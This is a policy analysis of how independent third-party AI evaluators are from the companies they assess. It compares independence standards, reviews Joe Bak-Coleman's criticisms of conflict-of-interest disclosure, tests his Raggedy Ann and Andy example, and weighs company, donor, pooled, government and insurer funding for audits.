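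Most of the 2026 engagements would score poorly. Evaluators who rely on a company's logs get at most 1 for evidence. If they also use an agent built on the company's model to read the logs, and nobody repeats the agent's work, they get 0 for shared components.

The scheme is less useful for the other two separations because it combines them in one score. An evaluator funded by donors but with no right to publish would score about the same as one funded by the company with full editorial control, though their problems are quite different. Ghanem and Al-Bander also list notified bodies under the top score, but a notified body that the company chooses and pays fits the description of a 2.

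| Rule | Technical | Managerial | Financial |
|---|---|---|---|
| AEF-1 | Evaluators choose their methods | No company control; limited redactions | No control through money or pay tied to results |
| September letter | Several organisations with privileged access | Editorial control and access to the board | No ownership or other significant business |
| *Frontier AI Auditing*, AAL-2 | Auditors rely mainly on direct evidence | Cooling-off periods and disclosed terms | No large dependence on one client |
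| Ghanem and Al-Bander, top score | No shared AI and reliable records | Third party appoints the auditor | Third party pays |
| EU notified bodies | No part in design or related consulting | Independent of the company and its rivals, but the company chooses | No stake in the system, but the company pays |

### Bak-Coleman's criticisms

The researcher Joe Bak-Coleman thinks that evaluators can meet such rules without being independent. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) traces links between the forum's members, AI companies and charities. In his account, billionaires who invest in AI companies also fund charities that pay for evaluators, and staff move between the companies, charities and evaluators. He suggests imagining the same arrangement with BP and Shell as the companies. He also quotes the test in METR's own conflict policy, which is whether a reasonable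 outsider who knew the full details would have "materially less trust" in the assessment.

People involved in the forum responded by pointing Bak-Coleman to AEF-1. He then criticised the standard in a second post, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026), published on 3 December.

He objects that the checklist covers only people who work for the company and the evaluator at the same time. Evaluators who recently left the company, consulted for it or expect a job there can truthfully answer no. By comparison, the scientific journal *PNAS* counts competing interests from the previous 48 months. He gives the example of a METR researcher who had recently left OpenAI and is credited in the Frontier Risk Report, which covered OpenAI. The report's checklist does not mention the researcher's old job.

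Another evaluator was discussing a job with Anthropic while METR was studying the company. Bak-Coleman took this from METR's own report, so METR seems to have disclosed more than the checklist required.

The usual defence is that experts are scarce. Andrew Freedman, who runs the non-profit Fathom, told NPR that the field consists of a few dozen organisations worldwide. Robin Bloomfield, a founder of the safety consultancy Adelard, said that people with the right expertise will probably have had contact with the companies during their careers. Scarcity is a good argument against banning former employees, but not against requiring them to disclose past jobs, since a four-year disclosure rule would exclude nobody.

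AEF-1 also leaves a gap for competitors' stakes. It bars control by the company whose system is under evaluation, but a rival could control the evaluator as long as the evaluator disclosed the rival's shares. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in April 2025, and Goodfire agreed to work with OpenAI in November 2026. Bak-Coleman acknowledges that the public announcements do not show whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire. But an evaluator that a rival has invested in could be too harsh instead of too lenient, and the AI Act's rule for notified bodies already deals with this risk.

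He also criticises AEF-1 for allowing donors to have undisclosed stakes in AI companies and for not addressing evaluators' hopes of future access. The checklist covers shares held by a spouse but omits many other personal ties.

Bak-Coleman shows that these conflicts exist but not that any of them changed a finding. Members sometimes go further than the checklist. METR has disclosed that it shares a research centre with some AI company staff and that some people on a project had close personal relationships with such staff. It has also adopted a policy on conflicts. These disclosures weaken the charge of concealment, but they depend on each organisation's willingness to make them, and a shared standard is supposed to remove that dependence.

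### Testing the Raggedy Ann and Andy example

Bak-Coleman illustrates the gaps with a story about two dolls from children's books. Raggedy Ann and her brother Andy start an AI company, and their father invests in it. Andy gives Ann his shares, leaves and sets up an evaluation organisation, which their father's charity funds. While Andy is evaluating the company, Ann offers him a job at four times his salary, plus shares. Andy fears that he would lose the job and future invitations if he wrote a critical report, so he writes a favourable one and takes the job. Bak-Coleman claims that no specific question in AEF-1's checklist would reveal any of this.

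| Conflict | AEF-1's specific questions | September letter | *Frontier AI Auditing* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Andy recently left the company | Missed | General duty to disclose | Cooling-off period, from AAL-2 |
| His sister has his old shares | Missed | General duty to disclose | Probably disclosed as a financial tie |
| Their father funds both sides | Missed | General duty to disclose | Probably disclosed as a financial tie |
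| Job offer during the evaluation | Missed | Barred if it depends on the findings | Cooling-off period delays the move |
| Hope of another invitation | Missed | Some protection from retaliation | Standard contracts help a little |

His claim holds up for the specific questions. But AEF-1 also has a general duty to disclose relevant conflicts, which would require an honest Andy to report nearly everything in the story. The example therefore shows a gap in the checklist more than in the whole standard. The weakness of the general duty is that it relies on Andy to recognise his own conflicts, and the agents in Moore and colleagues' experiments were poor judges of their own bias. A specific question about job offers would rely less on his judgement.

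Disclosure would not stop Andy from writing a favourable report either. The letter's ban on rewards that depend on findings comes close to preventing this, but Andy can guess the condition without Ann mentioning it. A cooling-off period works better, since he could not take the job soon afterwards whatever he wrote. He could still hope for another invitation, though, because the company would still choose its next evaluator.

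### Ways to pay evaluators

Several people have proposed new ways to pay evaluators, and each would replace one source of bias with another.

| Who pays | Bias it removes | Bias it brings in |
|---|---|---|
| The company under evaluation | Dependence on donors | Hope of future fees |
| Donors | The company's power over the budget | Donors' own stakes and beliefs |
| A pooled industry fund | Each company's power over its own evaluator | The industry's shared interest in mild findings |
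| Government | Dependence on the industry's money | Political preferences |

Company fees are the easiest funding for evaluators to arrange, but they are also the hardest to defend. A company's money can also compromise a test even if nobody changes their report. Romer's *A Harsh Lesson About the World of Tech* describes how OpenAI, without the public knowing, paid the research group Epoch AI to develop FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems for testing AI models. In return, OpenAI got access to the problems and solutions. When OpenAI reported a score of 25% for its o3 model, Epoch's lead mathematician admitted that the group had not yet verified it.

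Donations avoid this problem, and METR depends on them. But Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* calls philanthropic support unpredictable and too small for a field that has to grow. Donors with shares in AI companies may also prefer evaluators who are friendly to those companies. Publishing large donors' holdings would be an easy first step, but it would not help readers judge how large any bias is.

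Tech Policy Press proposes that AI companies pay into a common AI Assessment Fund, with the Frontier Model Forum convening its founding members to make the first payment. Because the payments would be voluntary, companies could reduce them together after a bad year. The Gujarat trial avoided this problem because its central pool did not depend on the plants for money. A compulsory levy, like the one that funds inspections of US audit firms, would also avoid it.

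Cost is probably not the obstacle. If the six companies that signed the White House accord each had four AAL-2 audits a year at $1 million each, the total would be $24 million a year, about a third of what METR raised in six months.

Government funding removes the industry's control of the money. But the Foundation for American Innovation's *Secret Loyalties in Government AI* warns that AI companies want government contracts, and that firms learn to anticipate what a regulator prefers. An administration that evaluates models could influence how they behave without asking for a change. This risk is greatest where the agency that judges the models also buys them, so a regulator with no purchasing role would be safer.

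*Frontier AI Auditing* also suggests that insurers could pay, since they lose money if they underestimate a risk. But they would have less reason to look for harms that their policies exclude. The paper does not recommend a model because there is little evidence on how the alternatives perform.

Some critics think the source of evaluators' funding is secondary. *Why AI Evaluation Regimes Are Bad* describes evaluators as subordinates of the companies because they depend on access to the companies' models. A pooled fund that let each company choose its own evaluator would leave that dependence in place, because evaluators would still need the companies to invite them back.
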